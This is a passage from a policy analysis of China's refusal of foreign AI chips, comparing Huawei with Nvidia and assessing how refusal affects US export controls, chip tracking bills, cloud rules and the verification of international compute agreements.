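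An end date for protection matters least. Brazil announced one eight years ahead, whereas South Korea kept out Japanese cars for decades. New competition seems to speed up improvement. Brazilian computer prices fell faster once buyers expected more imports, and in eastern France the automatic share of spinning machines rose from 9% in 1856 to 80% in 1868, after the import ban had ended. That is a good reason to end protection when an industry is ready, but it doesn't help a government predict which industries will ever be ready.

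### How China's AI chips compare

| Condition | AI chips | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment to buy or copy | Partly met | China has older lithography machines and can buy some packaging tools, but can't buy or yet copy the most advanced lithography |
| Companies with their own designs | Met | Huawei, Cambricon and others design their own chips |
| Enough sales to pay for the next product | Met | Chinese AI companies want more chips than domestic makers can supply |
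| Customers who can go elsewhere | Partly met | There are several domestic designers, but in a shortage even mediocre chips sell |
| Exports | Not met | Huawei can't meet demand at home |
| A frontier slow enough to catch | Not met | Nvidia is far ahead and its lead is likely to grow |
| An end date | Not met | Officials change the rules without a published schedule |

The frontier is the hardest of these to change. If Nvidia's best chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years and Huawei's doubled every year, Huawei would need more than nine years to close today's sevenfold gap. If the gap first widened to 17.5-fold, as Epoch AI expects in 2027, closing it would take almost 14 years from then. These figures are rough because they assume constant rates and ignore memory, but Huawei might not match Nvidia chip for chip even after a very good decade.

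China could set an end date now, but doing so would probably achieve little. Chinese makers could start exporting once they have chips to spare. Refusing Nvidia's chips doesn't help China reach the frontier or get the equipment it lacks.

### Software, volume and the manufacturing frontier

Refusal could still help parts of the industry. The computing power that China gets from its own chips is roughly

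number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved in use

Manufacturing volume determines the number of chips. A chip's peak speed depends on its design and on how advanced the factories are. The share of that speed achieved in use depends largely on software, but also on memory and the links between chips.

Refusal's added effect is likely to be largest in software and design, because engineers can improve both without restricted machinery. If better software raised Huawei's 910C from the 60% of an H100's performance that DeepSeek measured to the 76% its specifications imply, the chip would do 27% more work. A similar improvement across all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would add the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s without requiring more memory. Not all of the shortfall is due to software, and American denial already gives Chinese engineers a strong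 reason to work on software, but refusal plausibly brings in more of the country's best engineers.

Refusal's effect on manufacturing volume is more doubtful, because a new memory plant needs machinery, and it also needs steadier expected sales than China's H200 policy has offered. Lane's results suggest that lending to memory makers at low interest and making it easy for them to import equipment would be more direct. Refusal might add something to output by 2030, but probably much less than the subsidies do.

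Refusing foreign chips has probably added almost nothing to progress in the most advanced chip manufacturing. Making more advanced chips requires better lithography machines, and companies don't learn to build those by selling more processors made with older machines. US equipment controls had already given Chinese toolmakers a captive market before China first refused H20 chips. Russia's new jet engine likewise came from a programme that began before sanctions shut out its foreign rivals.

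### Why chips might break the pattern

The best reason to expect more from refusal than history suggests is that the customers are unusually skilled. DeepSeek's engineers can rewrite the software for a bad chip, whereas a Malaysian driver could do little about a bad Proton. Refusal pushes these customers to use Chinese chips years before they would have chosen to. Brazil offers some support for this view, because the computer makers that survived there had worked closely with demanding banks.

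Export controls also weaken one of the usual objections to protection. In *Testing the infant-industry argument* (Smith, 2018), an American Economic Association article, Juhász warns against using the French results to justify protection today, because multinational companies can now move technology and people between countries much more easily. A country may therefore reach the frontier quickly without protection. Chinese chipmakers have largely lost that option, so they have more need to learn through their own production.

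No earlier success combined restricted access to equipment with technology advancing as fast as AI chips. Japan's memory makers had to keep up with fast-moving technology, but they could buy foreign machines. French spinners couldn't legally buy British machines, but they could copy them, and they were still behind after 50 years. Juhász also stresses that France already had much of what mechanised spinning required, and that protection can be "an extremely blunt tool" where such conditions are missing. China has the engineers and customers for advanced chips but lacks the machines to make them.

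This second argument is stronger for manufacturing, while the skill of Chinese customers is an advantage in software. The balance would change if a Chinese company learned to mass-produce advanced lithography machines, because extra orders could then pay for better factories as well as more of the existing kind, and a protected market would be worth far more to Chinese chipmakers than it is today.

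## How long controls based on computing power last

Governments that want to slow, steer or monitor AI development often start with computing power, because the other ingredients are harder to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but training a leading model takes a very large building, as much electricity as a city uses, and chips that few factories can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each sensitive product that nuclear export rules cover. A *compute governance lever* uses that concentration to influence AI development by controlling or observing chips, the inputs for making them, or data centres. China's refusal of foreign chips weakens some of these levers and strengthens others.

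### What refusal does to each lever

| Lever | Does it depend on China accepting foreign chips? | Effect of refusal so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Yes | China gets fewer chips, but the threat of a cut-off loses force |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM | No | Slightly stronger, because more of China's computing power depends on these inputs |
| Location or usage checks built into chips | Yes, inside China | Weaker in China, unchanged elsewhere |
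| Rules for cloud providers | No, but Chinese companies must rent abroad | Stronger while they do |
| Counting chips to verify an agreement | No | Weaker, if refusal raises Chinese production |

Export limits reduce the computing power in China and give Washington bargaining leverage. By rationing H200s, China has reduced its own supply much as a US ban would. But this also weakens US leverage, because a threat to stop selling H200s puts little pressure on a government that keeps most of them out, and a future ban can't interrupt services that Chinese companies have already moved to Huawei's chips.

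Controls on equipment and memory apply whether or not China accepts finished processors. Refusal even closes a gap in the memory controls, because imported H200s contain memory that China can't legally buy separately. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would tighten the equipment controls. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the bill would restrict sales by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. ASML would also need US permission to service restricted machines in China. These machines need maintenance and spare parts for years, so the servicing restriction would affect equipment that Chinese factories already own.

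In November 2026 the United States also changed its rules for foreign foundries and cloud providers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, and have fewer ways to show otherwise when a chip's designer lacks American approval. This should make it harder for Huawei to obtain dies from TSMC through another shell company.

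The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, far fewer than the thousands of chips companies use to train a large model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

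Refusal strengthens controls based on computing power when Chinese companies that can't import chips rent them abroad instead. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using and cut off access within hours, whereas nobody can recall an H200 once it is in Shenzhen. The provider may also be able to tell what the customer is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, although researchers haven't systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. If Washington refuses most licences, however, it will push these customers towards Chinese chips or smugglers, which it can monitor much less closely.

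### The dispute over selling

In written remarks to Congress in December, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued that banning all chip sales to China would push the country to build up its own industry faster. On an earlier earnings call, he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that some members of the Trump administration agree and expect sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

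Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations and CSIS argue that China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sells, so sales give China more computing power now without keeping it dependent on American chips later. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes US sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei also has a stake in the policy, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

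Much of the disagreement comes down to how many domestic chips each imported chip replaces. Suppose American companies sell China chips with a computing power of N, and Chinese makers lose sales equal to a fraction d of that. Then

extra computing power in China = N × (1 − d)

sales lost by Chinese makers = N × d

If China admitted 600,000 H200s and d were 0.9, it would gain only about 60,000 H100-equivalents, because its own chipmakers would lose sales of about 540,000 H100-equivalents. Selling the chips would then work much as Huang says. If d were 0.1, China would gain about 540,000 and its chipmakers would lose about 60,000, and the critics would be right. Chinese chipmakers can currently sell everything they produce, so d is probably close to 0.1. Huang's argument is stronger for software, because engineers who work on Nvidia chips keep writing code for Nvidia's tools even when Huawei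 loses no orders.

China's behaviour weakens Huang's argument, because American permission to sell no longer takes away Huawei's protected market. Beijing admits some H200s for training, where d is low, but reserves most inference, where d is high, for domestic makers. The United States thus supplies the computing power China needs most while creating little Chinese dependence on American chips. Still, Chinese officials seem to share Huang's belief that unrestricted sales would hold back domestic chips.

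The critics can cite refusal as evidence that China wants self-reliance even when better chips are on offer. But refusal also weakens their warning about sales, at least for now, because Chinese companies have received only a small fraction of the H200s that Washington licensed. The remaining danger is that, while the offer stands, China can leave the chips in Hong Kong when domestic supply is adequate and admit them during a shortage or a race to train an important model. A licence that expires after a few months would make this flexibility less valuable.

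### What a constant lag is worth

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If a country stays L years behind and computing power doubles every D years, the gap is

gap = 2^(L/D)

With a lag of four years and a doubling time of 0.75 years, the gap is 2^5.33, or about 40-fold. A two-year lag gives a gap of about sixfold. If growth slowed to one doubling every 18 months, a four-year lag would also give a gap of only about sixfold. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is roughly a twenty-sixth of Nvidia's, which by this formula is a lag of about three and a half years.

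A 40-fold advantage in computing power matters a great deal when two countries compete over how many AI systems they can run or how many experiments their researchers can try. It may not matter for a capability that requires a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose, as an invented example, that training a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen took 100,000 H100-equivalents six months. Huawei will probably make more than eight times that many this year. Even a country with 40 times China's computing power could then no longer use export controls to keep the capability out of China.

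A government can also concentrate its chips. If a leading country divides its computing power equally among 40 projects, a rival with a fortieth of the total can match any one of them by putting everything into a single project. The rival would lose many commercial services, so it would probably do this only for a project it considered vital.

The amount of computing power needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve. If it halves every H years, and both countries have the improved methods, the follower reaches the capability later than the leader by

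delay = L × H/(D + H)

The follower's supply of computing power grows while the amount it needs for a given capability shrinks. If the supply doubles every nine months (D) and the amount needed halves every nine months (H), a four-year lag in chips delays that capability by only two years. The nine months for H is a guess, and the delay would be longer if the leader kept its methods secret.

The cost of running models has fallen much faster than that. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. At that rate, running a given model becomes 40 times cheaper in about 15 months. Some of the decline came from cheaper hardware rather than better methods,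 and GPT-3.5's performance was easy to match by 2024. But a lag in training chips offers little protection once a developer publishes a capable model's weights, because other people only need enough computing power to run it.

Export controls may also encourage developers to use computing power more efficiently, which weakens the controls. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers worked more on techniques such as compressing models and reducing the computing power needed to run them. Chinese developers also began copying open language-model projects more often around major US policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The timing fits scarcity as the cause, but Chinese AI research was expanding for many other reasons in those years.

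A delay can still be valuable if the leader uses it to prepare. Two years might be enough to repair vulnerable software, or to improve screening of orders for synthetic DNA, before a dangerous capability spreads. Controls that cause a delay are therefore more useful when combined with such preparations.

### Tracking chips and Chinese distrust

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, such as location signals from the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so a dishonest buyer might have time to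 move chips before the inspectors came.

To check a chip's location remotely, servers in known places send it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × response time / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key. With the key, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats protecting the key as the main security problem.

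The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

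Congressional leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that the text had been released and the House could vote that week. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require licences for remote access and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. The Blackwell ban would give Chinese chipmakers more certain protection than either government's changing H200 policy has, but 18 months is too short to build a memory plant.

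Calls in Congress for chip tracking had already given China a reason to distrust American chips by July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Officials who want China to refuse foreign chips can now point to an actual American bill. If they succeed, the tracking will cover fewer chips in China.

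Location tracking alone doesn't let Washington switch a chip off. But a Chinese company can't easily confirm that the tracking mechanism does nothing else, because a mechanism that resists tampering by the chip's owner is also hard for the owner to inspect. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and that licence would have to be verified before they could connect. This would come close to the remote off-switch that Chinese officials say they fear.

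This distrust has limits, since China admitted some H200s while the tracking bill was before Congress. Tracking is also aimed mostly at chips in other countries, where China's refusal to buy makes no difference. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he told senators that chips were being smuggled, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil may dislike tracking too, but they have few alternatives while Huawei can't meet demand in China.

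Checks on what a chip is doing will take longer to introduce than checks on where it is. One design that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, to stop the chip from working once it had used up its licensed amount of computation. Together the circuits would equal about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so they would need little space. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. If chipmakers began in early 2027, the checks would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. China may be making chips in large numbers by then, and those chips would have the checks only if China agreed to install them. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic about a separate security processor, which engineers might design and test in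 under two years and then add to existing chips.

### Counting chips when two countries make them

If the United States and China agreed to limit the largest AI training runs, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because chips come from few places and companies are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors would count the chips at an agreed starting point, then use cameras, visits or electronic checks to make sure none disappeared.

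When nearly all of China's AI chips came from Nvidia, American officials could have estimated how many it had from company records outside China. They can't do this for chips made by SMIC. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differed by as much as 600,000 chips, enough for several very large clusters.

The count also has to become more precise as the number of chips grows. If a country owns S chips, a forbidden training run needs N, and inspectors may be wrong by a fraction u, they can rule out a hidden run only if

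u × S < N

Suppose a forbidden run needs 100,000 chips. A country with one million chips could hide enough if inspectors missed 10% of them. If the country had 20 million chips, they would only have to miss 0.5%.

Inspectors with access to Chinese factories could check whether the number of finished chips matches the wafers that SMIC processed and the memory that CXMT supplied, after allowing for defects. A factory could cheat by overstating its defects. If it reported that 35% of its dies worked when the true figure was 40%, it could hide one working chip in eight. Inspectors would therefore have to test dies or watch the factory test them, but chipmakers guard their failure rates closely.

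Having two supply chains could also make an agreement fairer. China would be unlikely to let security circuits designed by American companies police its computing power. If both countries made chips, each could open its factories in return for access to the other's. They could also build security processors from published designs that both sides' engineers could examine. Ansari argues that such equipment doesn't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

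Some methods work with any maker's chips. Inspectors could limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups could answer users' questions but couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, which inspectors could check without seeing any code. But 128 of Nvidia's best chips would have about seven times the computing power of 128 of Huawei's, so negotiators would have to set the limit in computing power rather than in number of chips, and keep revising it as chips improved.

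Another proposal is to rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both governments trust, to confirm that the chips did what their owner reported. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order", and separate supply chains would make it harder to agree on whose chips to install. Physical inspection can make up for some of the missing technology, but only if governments let inspectors in.

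Refusal does more damage to agreements that offer chips as a reward. Belfield proposes a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with approved AI safety rules could import the most advanced chips. The offer would appeal little to a government that already refuses them. It could still attract countries that make no AI chips, until Huawei could sell them chips without conditions. After that, China and the United States would need to agree on the same conditions of sale. The nuclear suppliers' rules show that such agreements can work with many more than two producers.

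### Signs that a lever is expiring

The price of Nvidia servers in China is one of the best signs of whether export limits still work. If it fell towards the price elsewhere while imports remained restricted, Chinese companies would probably have found adequate substitutes. A fall after China released the H200s in Hong Kong would mean much less, because the added supply could explain it. If leading Chinese developers kept training on Ascends when they could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, that would be even better evidence than a fall in price.

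Equipment controls are weakening if Chinese factories increase their output of advanced chips using new Chinese lithography machines, or maintain it long after foreign companies stop servicing their foreign machines. Output in the first year or two after a servicing ban would be misleading, because factories can stockpile spare parts. Teardowns would show whether new Ascend chips still contained foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

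The cloud rule will face an early test in February 2027, when data centres that already serve Chinese companies must have licences. If few apply and Chinese demand for foreign computing seems to disappear, the customers may have moved to domestic chips, or they may be using companies registered elsewhere to hide their identity. A growing gap between outside estimates of Chinese chip production and later evidence from teardowns or company records would also suggest that chip counts were becoming less reliable.

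The time China takes to reproduce a dangerous capability measures the effect of controls more directly than any count of chips. If a Chinese laboratory using only Chinese chips matched a leading American model after 12 months, and the next one after six, controls would be delaying China less, even if the gap in computing power stayed at 40-fold. For controls on other countries, the clearest warning would be large Huawei sales to foreign customers who could have bought from Nvidia. Such sales are unlikely while chips are scarce in China.
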